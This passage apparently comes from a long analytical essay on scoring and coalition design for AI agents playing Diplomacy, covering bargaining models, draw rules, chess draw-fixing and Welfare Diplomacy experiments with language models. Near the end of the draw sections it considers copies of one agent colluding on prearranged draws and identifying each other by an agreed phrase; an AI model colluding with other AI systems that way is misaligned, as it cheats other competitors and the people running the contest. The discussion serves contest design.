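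When a player loses almost nothing by helping one rival over another, the payoffs barely affect its choice. A human kingmaker may act out of gratitude or spite, and a trained agent may favour one rival because of an accident of its training, which would be hard to predict from the payoff rule. Threats are also more believable when the player would lose little by carrying them out. Calhamer would have preferred a lower winning target, such as 16 or even 12 centres, because 18 takes so long to reach, but he thought lower targets were too vulnerable to players who threatened to throw the game to somebody. A designer who lowers the target to save computing time would face the same problem.

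### Who makes the offer

The core and the Shapley value don't depend on who proposes first. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced a model in which this matters, and the model has become the standard account of bargaining under majority rule. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) works out the case of three players who divide a dollar. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if at least one other player accepts. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random.

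The solution assumes that players don't condition their behaviour on earlier rounds. When all three are equally likely to propose, each expects 1/3 if the talks continue, so each will accept an offer of 1/3. The proposer needs only one partner and therefore offers 1/3 to one player, nothing to the other, and keeps 2/3. Before anyone knows who will propose, each player expects

(1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3,

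counting the chances of being the proposer, the partner and the player left out. That matches the Shapley value at 12-11-11, although the players never actually divide the dollar equally. If each delay shrinks the dollar to a fraction δ of its size, a partner will accept δ/3 and the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3. With δ = 1/2, the proposer gets 5/6.

Giving the players 45, 45 and 9 votes changes none of these shares, since any two still have a majority. Even if the large players get to propose more often, everyone still expects 1/3, because the large players choose the small one as their partner often enough to offset their advantage (90% of the time in the symmetrical solution). Under Gamson's law, an older idea, partners share in proportion to the votes they bring, so a player with 45 votes would get 5/6 of the dollar in a coalition with the nine-vote player.

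Frechette and colleagues tested both predictions by having groups of three students divide $30. Experienced players with more votes did not get a larger share, which is strong evidence against Gamson's law. When large players were more likely to propose, experienced large players included the small player in 77% of their proposals and the other large player in 47%. About 85% of all proposals by experienced players gave money to only as many people as a majority needed.

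The proposer's advantage was much smaller than the model predicts. In accepted proposals, the proposer kept between 49% and 55% on average, against a predicted 67%. Players rejected about 97% of offers below a third, as predicted, but they also rejected many offers slightly above it. Larger demands were rejected so often that modest proposals earned about as much as any proposal could. Each version had only 12 to 18 experienced players, so the percentages are rough, but the gap from 67% is large and appears in every version.

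Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment of this kind up to 2018 and found much the same. Coalitions with just enough members for a majority were the most common, proposers asked for more than their partners got, and most groups agreed immediately. Experience and conversation both brought play closer to the model. But players also retaliated against people whose proposals had failed and against those who had supported them, and the standard solution rules out such retaliation. Diplomacy players bargain with the same six people for many turns, so they have far more past behavior to remember.

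*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives another reason for generous proposals. To find the partner who will accept the smallest share, a proposer must work out what everyone would get if the offer failed, which is difficult even in a game of three rounds. A proposer who isn't sure may offer closer to equal shares to reduce the risk of rejection. This seems likely to apply to AI agents too, at least those that can't search far ahead.

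Small changes to the bargaining model can also alter its predictions. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) analysed a game very similar to Baron and Ferejohn's and found that power was proportional to voting weight, because proposers could usually replace one heavy voter with several light ones. The Shapley value generally gives a different answer. A designer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between predicted shares of 0.30 and 0.33. The prediction that allies will recruit no more partners than they need is more reliable.

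### What learning agents agree to

All of these models assume that players can see which alliances are worthwhile. Agents that learn by trial and error may never find them because of the alliance dilemma, in which greed or fear keeps two players out of an alliance that would benefit both.

Hughes and colleagues counted such dilemmas in their random three-player games by fixing one player's strategy at each of 11 settings, from never to always choosing a given action, and checking whether the other two players then faced a dilemma. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was more predictable. In one game, Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two loses, and those two split the point. Two allies can therefore get 1/2 each by both choosing the opposite of the third player. But whichever ally switches first gets nothing, and learning agents nearly always ended up copying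 the third player for 1/3 each.

They tried contracts as a remedy. On every turn of the chip game, Gifting, each agent could name a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted in return. If two agents' offers matched, the software forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently traded chips and shared the win. When all three could, their rewards during training became erratic as they competed for partners. The voting model may explain why. Any two players in Gifting can take the whole point, as at 12-11-11, so the core is empty and a player who is left out can always tempt one of the others away.

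A gentler version let agents break a contract and fined them one point if they hadn't carried it out within six steps. This was harder to learn because the agents acted at random early in training and broke most of their contracts, so they learned to sign nothing. To prevent this, the researchers made agents offer a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first signed agreements to discard chips, which they were doing anyway, and only later agreements to exchange them. They gave fewer gifts than under forced compliance, probably because partners still broke some contracts.

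Bachrach and colleagues, also at DeepMind, made every agreement binding and the prize divisible, which let them compare learned bargains with the Shapley value. Five agents had weights of around 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to win. In the first game, Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a split of the prize. If anyone in the proposed team refused, the game either went on to another proposer or ended with everyone getting nothing. The second game, Team Patches, was played on a 15-by-15 grid. Agents walked to coloured patches and announced how much they wanted, and the game ended when the agents on one patch had enough weight and their demands added up to no more than the prize. With a prize of 7, for example, agents of weight 7 and 8 on the same patch would win if they demanded 3 and 4.

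The agents trained for 500,000 games and then played Propose-Accept on unfamiliar sets of weights. An agent in a group of five learners averaged 0.203 of the prize. A hand-written program that took the same seat and asked for shares in proportion to weight averaged 0.178. The paper reports this as a 10% advantage. The two figures imply 14%, but five agents sharing one prize can't average more than 0.200 each, so 10 to 12% is more plausible. A program that used Shapley values instead of weights averaged 0.185. Neither program was a strong opponent, since each refused half of the offers that exactly matched the fair share its formula gave.

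In both games, the agents' average winnings were close to their Shapley values on most sets of weights, except the unequal ones. There, strong agents still won more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that the learning process causes this, because each agent has to adapt to others that keep changing. A limited ability to compute Shapley values doesn't seem to be the cause. A smaller network learned to predict them well when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, and telling the bargaining agents everyone's Shapley value didn't change the pattern.

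The learned bargains were more equal than the Shapley values, and equilibrium play would not explain this either, at least in the one example that the paper solves in full. In that example, two agents have weight 0.4, three have weight 0.2, and a team needs a total weight of 1. With ten rounds of bargaining, the equilibrium gives each heavy agent 0.315 and each light one 0.124, which is slightly more unequal than the Shapley values of 0.300 and 0.133.

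An agent's starting position also affected its share. When the researchers started the heaviest agent next to a patch, it could begin bargaining before the others and got a large share. When they started it further away, the weaker agents had time to form a team without it, and its share fell considerably even though its weight and Shapley value stayed the same. In Diplomacy, England and Turkey might hold 18 centres between them and still be too far apart to support each other's attacks, so a designer has to check a predicted coalition against the map.

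Recent research has moved towards Nash stability, a weaker test than the core. A set of coalitions is Nash stable if no single player would rather join another coalition or be alone, even if some group could do better by leaving together. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies this test to teams of language models. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies how to learn stable arrangements from records of play, and allows an agent to belong to several coalitions at once. This suits Diplomacy, where Germany might work with England against France and with Austria against Russia in the same turn. However, its model assumes that any two agents benefit equally from working together, which is rarely true of an alliance that ends in a solo victory.

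Another line of work looks for the grouping with the highest total worth. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) describes research in which agents start out not knowing what their potential partners can do and learn by repeatedly forming coalitions. Maximising the total is useful when the groups do separate jobs, but it is little help in a constant-sum game. At 12-11-11, every grouping that contains a winning pair has a total worth of 1, so the designer can't use the total to predict which pair will form.

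## Deciding what a draw is worth, and handling draws agreed in advance

Because a solo win can't be shared, allies who stay loyal to each other usually have to settle for a draw. Whether the survivors agree to one depends on how its reward compares with that of playing on. A designer who compares the two can predict which players will stop too early, which will refuse to stop, and when players would benefit from agreeing on the result before the game starts.

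### When to accept a draw

Suppose a draw would pay a player d, on a scale where a solo pays 1 and a defeat pays 0. If the game continues, the player wins with probability p, loses with probability q, and otherwise comes back to a draw worth d. Playing on is then worth p + (1 − p − q)d, which is more than d when

p/(p + q) > d.

The left side is the fraction of wins among the player's wins and defeats. A player who would get 1/3 from a draw should play on only if they expect more than one win for every two defeats. The rule is the same however likely a decisive result is, because a player who plays on and still draws gets the same 1/3.

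The next table applies this to the leader and the smallest player at 17-11-6. A defeat here includes being eliminated before the others agree to a draw.

| Rule | Leader's draw payoff | Defeats the leader can risk per win | Smallest player's draw payoff | Defeats the smallest can risk per win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | 0 | No limit | 0 | No limit |
| Flat draw value | 0.10 | 9 | 0.10 | 9 |
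| Draw-size | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Proportional | 0.50 | 1 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| C-Diplo | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| Tribute | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 4.9 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 11.4 |

Winner-takes-all scoring encourages every player to gamble, while draw-size scoring treats the leader and the smallest player alike. The last four rules encourage the leader to settle for a draw and the smallest player to gamble. That is awkward for a designer who wants leaders to try to win and small powers to try to stop them.

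If a defeat is worth ℓ, the condition becomes p/(p + q) > (d − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). Under webDiplomacy's old points per supply centre, the second player at 17-11-6 gets 0.333 for the draw and 0.294 for losing with ten centres. That player could risk 17 defeats for each win, compared with two under draw-size scoring. Giving losers points therefore encourages reckless play as well as surrender.

The formula assumes that d stays fixed, which is its weakest point. A leader with 17 centres is unlikely to lose outright, but a failed attack might leave them in a worse draw, say at 15-12-7. Under sum-of-squares, the worse draw lowers the leader's payoff by 0.11, so the attack needs at least a 24% chance of winning the game. Under proportional scoring it needs 11%, and under draw-size scoring any chance is enough.

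Small players can also gamble for a larger share of a draw instead of a win. Calhamer noticed that allies holding off a leader sometimes take "pot-shots at one another", hoping to gain a centre without wrecking the alliance. Suppose the smallest player could take a centre from the second player, making the position 17-10-7, at some risk of letting the leader win. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the attempt is worthwhile if that risk is below 28%, and under proportional scoring if it is below 14%. It is never worthwhile under draw-size scoring or a flat draw value.

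The formula also assumes that players are neutral about risk and value a later win as much as an immediate one. A cautious player whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payoff would want 58% of decisive results to be wins before turning down a draw worth 1/3. Discounting also raises the threshold. With the factor of 0.99 per step that Hughes and colleagues used, a win 20 turns later is worth 18% less, so an agent sure of a decisive result at that point would need a 41% chance of winning, instead of 33%, to turn down the draw.

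Without these complications, players under a fixed-total rule would have little reason to agree to a draw. Their payoffs from the draw add up to 1, and so do their expected payoffs from playing on. If they agree on the odds, they can't all gain by stopping, and anyone who expects more from continuing can refuse. A draw should then pass only when no one can make progress. Calhamer thought most positions players reach are probably draws with best play, which would explain many of the draws in human games. Tiredness and caution may account for others. Agents that don't tire or discount future payoffs may play on much longer than people do.

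### Agreeing before the game starts

Under draw-size scoring, the seven players average 1/7 each. Suppose k of them agree beforehand to eliminate the others and draw, and the plan works with probability s. If they get nothing when it fails, each member expects s/k, which beats 1/7 when

s > k/7.

A pact of two must succeed at least 29% of the time, a pact of three 43% and a pact of four 57%. These figures are slightly too strict, since members of a failed pact sometimes survive or win anyway. A three-player pact that succeeds 60% of the time gives each member 0.20 and leaves the four outsiders with 0.10 each.

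Calhamer expected such players to do better than average until the others caught on, but he doubted they would reach the top places in a tournament. The scoring supports his doubt, because a member of a three-way draw never scores more than 1/3.

Nothing enforces the pact, so each member has to decide when to break it. Once the outsiders have gone, the acceptance rule applies with d = 1/k. A member of a three-player pact should try for a solo if they expect more than one win for every two defeats. The other two may join forces and draw without them, which should count as a defeat. Two members can also turn on the third before accepting a draw. Success raises each of their shares from 1/3 to 1/2, so the attempt is worthwhile if it works more than two-thirds of the time, even if they get nothing when it fails.

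A pact is easier to keep when its members expect to play together again. In the example above, membership is worth 0.057 more per game than ordinary play. If betraying the others gives a member an even chance of winning or losing everything, the betrayal is worth 0.167 more than the three-way draw, or about as much as the pact would add over three more games. A player who expects to meet the same partners in more games than that should stay loyal, provided that a betrayal would end the pact.

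Diplomacy Across the Board's *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)* describes human players who ally with friends in game after game because they know each other, and players who share two games at once and promise help in one in return for help in the other. Some players also keep to an alliance mainly so that others will trust them later.

### A draw on the first turn

The largest possible pact includes all seven players and needs no fighting. If they agree to a draw before anybody moves, each player gets 1/7 under draw-size scoring. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Russia, which starts with four centres, gets 16/70 (about 0.23), and everyone else gets 9/70 (about 0.13).

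Whether that is a good deal depends on what each power would normally get. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) scored past human games on webDiplomacy by sum-of-squares. Russia averaged 14.8%, so an immediate draw would raise its score by about half. Austria, England and Italy averaged between 11.0% and 12.6%, so they would also gain slightly. France, Germany and Turkey averaged between 15.0% and 18.2%, so they would do better to refuse. The proposal fails if everyone knows these averages, but agents that haven't learned them might accept.

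Proportional scoring has a different problem, in that an immediate draw leaves about a third of the points unawarded. Twelve of the 34 centres have no owner at the start, so if a player with c centres gets c/34, the seven players get only 0.65 between them. Dividing by the number of owned centres instead awards all the points, with 0.18 for Russia and 0.14 for each of the others.

A flat draw value makes the first-turn draw most tempting. Suppose that 40% of games end in a solo and the other 60% in a three-way draw. The 60% is roughly the share of draws in Paquette and colleagues' collection, and the size of the draws is invented. A typical player then wins 5.7% of games, shares a draw in 25.7% and loses the remaining 68.6%. The acceptance rule gives

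0.057/(0.057 + 0.686) = 0.077,

so any flat value above 0.077 makes an immediate seven-way draw better than ordinary play. The value of 0.10 that captainmeme suggested is above that line. Each player would average 0.083 by playing and get 0.10 by stopping at once. Human players would probably play anyway because they came for a game, but an agent trained only on the payoff has no such reason.

This quantifies Calhamer's warning about draws that are worth too much or too little. Lowering the flat value to 0.07 removes the first-turn draw under these assumptions. But the second player at 17-11-6 then loses only 0.07 by letting the leader win, and should abandon the defence for any gamble that offers at least one win in 14 decisive results.

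Draw-size scoring avoids the first-turn problem because an early draw creates no extra points for the group, and it still gives each defender 0.33. Its weakness is that a smaller pact gives each member a larger share. A designer who prefers the flat value can keep it at 0.10 and forbid draws until late in the game.

### Soviet draws in chess

The best-documented case of suspected draw-fixing comes from chess. A draw is worth half as much as a win, so two equal players expect half a point each whether they play to win or agree to a draw. Agreeing saves energy and removes the risk of losing. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone else, both benefits put the other competitors at a disadvantage.

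The 1962 Candidates tournament in Curaçao chose the challenger for the world chess title. The Soviet players Petrosian, Keres and Geller drew all twelve of their games with each other and took the first three places. Sports Illustrated's *winning without really trying* (1962) reported that some of these games lasted only 18 or 21 moves, while the American Bobby Fischer and others were trying to win every game. Fischer later accused the Soviets of fixing the event. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, he also accused a fourth Soviet player, Korchnoi, of losing to the other three on purpose, which would have helped them much more than a draw.

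In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) tested the wider suspicion with results from international and Soviet events between 1940 and 1978. Soviet players won all five of the Candidates tournaments they examined. In their simulations, such a sweep had a 60% probability if the Soviets drew with each other by arrangement and 25% if they didn't. The sweep alone is weak evidence, since collusion makes it only 2.4 times as likely. The individual results are stronger evidence, because Moul and Nye found them consistent with arranged draws and inconsistent with real competition among the Soviets.

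The size of the benefit is uncertain. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) describes an earlier version of the work, in which the estimated probability of a sweep under collusion was above 75%. The two versions cover different periods, so the drop to 60% may come from the data, the model or both.

Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, analyzed the scores from Curaçao differently, treating each game as a contest between the two players and an imaginary third competitor that wins whenever the game is drawn. Hankin found evidence of collusion that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, and evidence that the collusion worked. Scores can show that certain players drew with each other unusually often, but not whether officials ordered the draws or the players were friends who were tired and found draws convenient.

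A program doesn't get exhausted, so the main benefit of the Soviet draws may not apply to AI agents, but the reduction in risk would. If a tournament rewards a team only for first place, two copies of an agent could draw with each other and take risks only against outsiders.

### Three points for a win

English league football offers a test of what happens when draws become less valuable. In 1981 the league raised a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one, hoping for more attacking play. Most other countries followed in the 1990s. The change cut the value of a draw from 1/2 of a win to 1/3. If two teams are level late in a match, both should then attack when each expects to win between one-third and two-thirds of the games that don't end in a draw. Under the old points, only the team with the better chances should attack.

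The measured effect of awarding three points for a win instead of two is small. Moschini (2008), in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*, used 30 years of results from 35 countries and found statistically significant increases in goals and decreases in draws under the new rule. But Haugen and Heen (2018), in *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives*, report that 27% of matches in England's top division were draws both before and after the change.

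Reade and van Ours (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions Matter*, studied the English fifth tier, which from 1983 to 1986 gave three points for an away win and only two for a home win. Draws made up 26% of matches in those years, compared with 25% in the two seasons before and in the season after. The rule had no significant effect on results. These findings are consistent if the true effect is a percentage point or two, which would be detectable across 35 countries but not in one small league.

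Stronger incentives also changed behaviour that the league hadn't meant to change. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared how teams played in the league with how the same teams played in a competition whose points hadn't changed, which is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. The teams attacked more, but they also put much more effort into spoiling their opponents' play. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta report that the two effects cancelled out and the number of goals stayed the same, partly because teams in the lead became more cautious. A larger gap between a win and a draw makes a lead more worth protecting.

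Part of the reason may be that people aren't neutral about risk. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* found 18% more draws than expected even after the rule was adopted, and explains them with prospect theory, which holds that a loss hurts people more than an equal gain pleases them. Leagues that changed the incentives for losing reduced draws to the expected level or below. A trained agent that maximises expected points shouldn't share this aversion to losing, so cutting the value of a draw might affect it more than it affected footballers.

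The same work found that draws had started to fall two seasons before the rule changed, which suggests that something else also contributed. Chess shows more clearly how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that the share of draws in classical chess rose by about four percentage points from late 2020, although a draw was still worth half a point. The timing matches the release of a much stronger free chess program, but the data don't show how players used it. If the scoring had also changed that year, a researcher could easily have attributed the increase to the new rule.

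Haugen and Heen raise a different objection to awarding three points for a win, and it matters more for agents that meet repeatedly. Two teams that play each other twice can agree to win one match each, which gives both teams three points, while two draws would give them only two. If the teams are equally likely to win, draw or lose each match, they average 2.67 points over two matches without a deal, so the swap gains each team a third of a point. They gain nothing from it if a win is worth exactly twice as much as a draw.

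To look for such deals, the researchers compared 25 European leagues. Evenly matched teams should draw more often unless they are swapping wins, but the researchers found no link between a league's balance and its draw rate. They call this inconsistent with honest competition, which seems much too strong. With only 25 leagues, the estimate is so imprecise that the most balanced league's draw rate could be anywhere from five percentage points below the least balanced league's to eight points above it.

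The incentive is real, though, and much larger in Diplomacy with a flat draw value. Two allies who draw twice get 0.20 each over the two games. If they take turns helping each other to a solo, they get 1 each. Under draw-size scoring, taking turns earns no more than two two-way draws, but still more than two of the three-way draws that players usually reach.

### Banning the offer

Chess organisers have also tried to stop draws by restricting offers. The best-known attempt began at a tournament in Sofia in 2005. Under the rule, which Chess Daily News reproduces, players could not offer each other a draw. They could ask for one only through the chief arbiter, and only if a position had occurred three times, there was an endless series of checks, or the position was theoretically drawn.

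Critics immediately said that players who wanted a draw could repeat moves until they got one. A reader commented on Chess Daily News that 60% of the games at that first event were drawn. In the comments under Quality Chess' *Pawn Sacrifice*, the chess author Jacob Aagaard argued that such rules aim for more fighting games, whatever the result, and that they succeed. Another reader instead credited a new generation of aggressive players. None of this is good evidence, because it consists of opinions and one tournament with no comparison.

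Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, suggests changing the payoff for repetition instead. White, who moves first and has a small advantage, would lose by causing a threefold repetition, while Black could still draw that way. Qi tested this by having the chess program Stockfish play itself at several strengths. Draws became less common, and both sides often won more games. Applying the penalty to both colours increased White's advantage, because Black needs repetition more as a defence.

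The experiment is limited because Stockfish didn't learn the new rule. Qi removed the repeating moves from White's choices instead. The experiment still shows that a designer can make one way of drawing less attractive without changing the value of every draw.

Qi's tests also used a setting called contempt, which makes the program avoid draws at +50 and accept them readily at −50. A programmer can therefore make an agent more or less willing to draw than the payoff rule implies.

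### How SearchBot voted

The Diplomacy agent SearchBot had such a setting, consisting of two voting conditions. Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built the agent by training a network to imitate human players, then having it search for better orders before each move. In 116 anonymous games without messages against people on webDiplomacy, it won 16, drew 43 and lost 57.

The website had no way for a program to vote for a draw, so the researchers entered SearchBot's votes by hand. They voted for a draw if SearchBot hadn't gained a centre in two game-years, or if its projected sum-of-squares score was below its score from an immediate draw. The second condition is a version of the acceptance rule, with the agent's own forecast in place of p and q.

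Most of these games, however, used draw-size scoring, which makes a three-way draw worth 0.33 to each player. Under sum-of-squares, an immediate draw at 17-11-6 is worth 0.65 to the leader and 0.08 to the smallest player. If SearchBot were leading and projected a score of 0.60, it would vote for the draw, although it would actually receive only 0.33 and a solo might be close. If it were the smallest player and projected 0.10, it would have no reason to accept, although it would actually receive 0.33. The mismatch makes the agent too willing to settle when it leads and too reluctant when it is weak, unless the two-year condition applies.

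SearchBot scored 26.6% under the rules of the games it joined and would have scored 30.9% if every game had used sum-of-squares. If defeats scored nothing, its draws averaged about 0.35 under the actual rules and 0.46 under sum-of-squares, so it was usually one of the larger survivors. These figures don't measure how many points SearchBot lost through the wrong voting condition, because different votes would have changed the games. The simple fix is to calculate both sides of the comparison with the payoff rule in force.

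The two-year condition also ignores the payoffs, and opponents who knew about it could get SearchBot's vote by blocking the agent for two years. A condition based on the agent's real prospects would be harder to exploit.

SearchBot also had trouble with the alliances that produce draws. When one power was about to win unless the others cooperated, the agent sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In some positions, the researchers confirmed that this happened because the agent considered only a sample of possible orders, none of which could prevent the loss. They also suspected that it had seen too few endgames in training and couldn't predict how others would react to an attack. Raising the value of a draw wouldn't help an agent that never considers the orders needed to get one, so the designer should check for this before blaming the payoff rule.

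### Making pacts harder to keep

Agents can settle into a draw without any vote, as the learners in Gifting did when they all discarded their chips, so controls on voting can address only part of the problem. A secret vote makes a pact harder to enforce, because the partners can't see who refused the draw and punish that player. In a pact of three, each loyal partner learns only that one of the other two refused, so a player preparing a solo can stay hidden. But honest defenders can't check each other's votes either, so secrecy may also weaken an alliance against a leader.

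A minimum game length prevents a draw on the first turn. Players can still wait for the permitted date by ordering all their units to hold, much as chess players repeat moves. But waiting is riskier in Diplomacy than in chess, because someone may attack. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that somebody breaks the peace, the peace will last ten years only 35% of the time. The rule does little against a pact of three, which needs several years to eliminate the others anyway.

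Lowering the value of a draw makes a pact less rewarding and more tempting to break. It also weakens resistance to a leader and, in a series of games, gives allies a reason to take turns winning. A designer who lowers the draw value should therefore also limit how often the same agents meet.

Anonymous pairing helps prevent prearranged draws, because players who don't know who they are facing can't easily return a favour from an earlier game. It works less well in self-play, where copies of one agent can share a habit of accepting early draws without needing to recognise each other. Mixing in agents with different training would at least expose that habit to opponents who exploit it. If agents can send messages, hiding their names isn't enough, because they might identify themselves by an agreed phrase.

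Limiting repeated meetings makes the pact less valuable to its members. In the earlier example, a member tempted by an even gamble stayed loyal only if they expected about three more games with the same partners. Assigning new opponents for each game removes that reason to stay loyal, provided that nobody carries a reputation from one group to the next.

Chess went further after the controversy over Curaçao, when the international chess federation, FIDE, replaced the Candidates tournament with knockout matches. In a two-player match, any half point one player gives away goes to the other, so the two can't both gain at a third competitor's expense. Diplomacy needs seven players, so designers of Diplomacy contests can't copy this solution, but they can avoid entering several copies of the same agent in one game when the prize goes to the team behind it.

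## Letting agents gain together: general-sum payoffs and binding agreements

When payoffs add up to a fixed total, members of a pact can gain points only by taking them from players outside it. A designer who wants agents to look for gains that everyone can share therefore has to let the total vary. Even with a fixed total, the designer can help smaller groups cooperate by enforcing their agreements.

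### Points for centres without units

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) lets the players' total payoff vary by rewarding them for centres they don't use to support units. The variant keeps the map and the orders but changes three rules. After each winter, players receive welfare points equal to the number of centres they own minus their units on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years, so nobody wins by reaching 18 centres. Each player's payoff is the welfare points they have accumulated, regardless of how many the others have.

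Players can keep fewer units than their centres would support. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while a player with five centres and two units earns three points. Keeping a unit for ten years therefore lowers its owner's score by ten points. The unit may still be worth keeping, because it can defend centres or capture new ones, and each captured centre adds a point a year for as long as its new owner can hold it without a unit.

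The seven players earn 34 points a year between them if they own all 34 centres and have no units, and none if every centre supports a unit. In the best plan that Mukobi and colleagues describe for the real map, everyone captures the neutral centres peacefully in the first year and then disbands all their units. Six players end up with five centres each and Italy with four, so in a ten-year game they earn 50 points each and Italy earns 40.

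A simpler way to make the total vary would be to end the game on a fixed date and score each player by the square root of their centre count. At five centres, gaining one would add 0.21 and losing one would subtract 0.24, so a war with equal chances of either would lower a player's expected score. Mukobi and colleagues considered this kind of rule but expected players to collect the neutral centres and then stand still, which requires little cooperation. Disarming requires more cooperation, because each unit a player disbands leaves a centre that another player could capture.

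### When to disarm

A small version of the game shows how players can disarm without inviting an attack. Each player starts with one unit on a home centre, next to their own neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border each other. In the first year everyone moves into their neutral centre, so each player has two centres and one unit. They wait until the winter of year k, when they all disband their units together. If anyone breaks the plan, the others take that player's centres.

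Each player earns one point a year before disarming and two points a year from year k onwards. Over T years that makes

(k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1.

In a ten-year game, disarming in the first winter gives each player 20 points. Each year of delay lowers that by one point, to 11 in the last winter.

Mukobi and colleagues prove that with at least six players the plan is an equilibrium for every k except T − 2. To see why year T − 2 is different, suppose one player builds a second unit in year k while the others disarm. The table shows what happens after a successful attack.

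| Winter of year | Attacker's centres | Attacker's units | Points that year | Points from disarming | Attacker's total gain so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| k + 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| k + 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| k + 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The attacker comes out ahead only if the game stops after two years. If it stops a year earlier, the attacker can at best break even, and if it lasts another year, the others have time to rearm and take everything back.

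So the players all prefer to disarm early, but an early date works only if they can organise a counterattack. Disarming in the last winter is safer because nobody has time to exploit it. This choice tests cooperation in a way that a fixed-total game can't, because no equilibrium in a fixed-total game is better for everybody than another. Keeping the final year secret would make an attack harder to time, but the players would also be less sure how long they had to punish one.

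The proof depends on a symmetrical map where every player can reach all the others. On the Diplomacy map, Turkey can do little to punish an attack on England, so neighbours may have to do most of the enforcing under a general agreement to disarm.

### Who gets the disputed centre

Players who agree to disarm may still disagree about who should own which centres. Mukobi and colleagues change the small map so that two players border the same neutral centre. If everyone disarms in the first winter of a ten-year game, the player who gets that centre earns 20 points and the other earns 10. This is an equilibrium whichever of the two gets the centre, and no player can do better without hurting another. But if both keep sending their only unit there, they block each other, and each earns nothing because it has as many units as centres.

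The real map has similar disputes. Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all claim some of Serbia, Bulgaria, Romania and Greece, and they lose points if they fight over them for long.

If players could trade welfare points, the player who got the disputed centre could give five to the other player, leaving each with 15. Mukobi and colleagues considered allowing such trades but left them out after the Diplomacy players they consulted gave mixed opinions. Tossing a coin for the centre would also give each player 15 points on average, if the loser accepted the result.

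### Peaceful agents and a single attacker

The first agents to play Welfare Diplomacy were language models from 2023, among them GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Mukobi and colleagues gave them the rules in a prompt, without further training, and had seven copies of the same model play ten-year games with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model played five games.

Each group's score was the seventh root of its Nash welfare, which is the product of the players' average points per year. This rewards even results, since the score is zero if any player earns nothing. The peaceful plan described above would score about 4.8. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat players who chose their orders at random. Many of the others did no better than random play, and some did worse. Allowing more rounds of messages raised the scores.

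GPT-4's games followed the peaceful plan quite closely. The players took neutral centres, began disbanding units and very rarely tried to enter occupied territory. But an equilibrium also requires a response to anyone who breaks the plan, so the researchers introduced an attacker. It played like the other agents until they had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. It then switched to a program that Anthony and colleagues had trained on standard Diplomacy. Once it had more than ten centres or only two years were left, it went back to disarming.

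A lone attacker did better than it would have by cooperating. Two attackers captured more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less than a lone attacker. The researchers played only one game with each choice of attackers, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the transcripts leave little doubt about the weakness. Austria disbanded its last unit after noticing that Germany was overrunning its neighbours. Turkey lost every centre it owned and still reasoned that it had maximised its points by disarming.

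Human players expected something different from what the models did. When Mukobi and colleagues asked for opinions on Diplomacy forums, players thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree early on and keep their word. They predicted ordinary expansion at first, then more disarmament, with betrayals still likely near the end. One worried that a player could settle behind an unbreakable defensive line and collect points without regard for the rest of the board. These were only predictions, since nobody had played the variant yet, but the models clearly did not play in a way that experienced players considered sensible.

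A later experiment suggests that newer models still depend on communication to do well. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had seven copies of the 31-billion-parameter language model Gemma 4 play four-year games. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they were silent or received random ones. They then split the players into two language groups with a translation program between them. Average welfare changed little, but the number of failed orders and contested provinces varied more.

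One of the translation errors turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors had more conflicts, with a correlation of 0.34, but almost the same average welfare. The error appeared only 46 times in 75 games, and those games also differed in language and translation program, so it may not have caused the conflicts. Since all seven players were copies of one model, the experiment doesn't show whether newer models can deal with an attacker.

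An agent can also turn Welfare Diplomacy back into an ordinary contest by caring about its rank. If every player tries to maximise their own points minus the average of the other six, those differences always add up to zero. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, tries to prevent this by instructing the agent to maximise its own points and not worry about having the most. Austria in the earlier experiment had the same rules but still wanted to stay competitive with France, which was leading. Ranking the finished agents by who scored most in each game would encourage that attitude.

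### Rewarding agents for what others get

Instead of changing the game's payoffs, a designer can add some of the other players' payoffs to each agent's own reward. With two players, agent i would maximise

rᵢ + w·rⱼ

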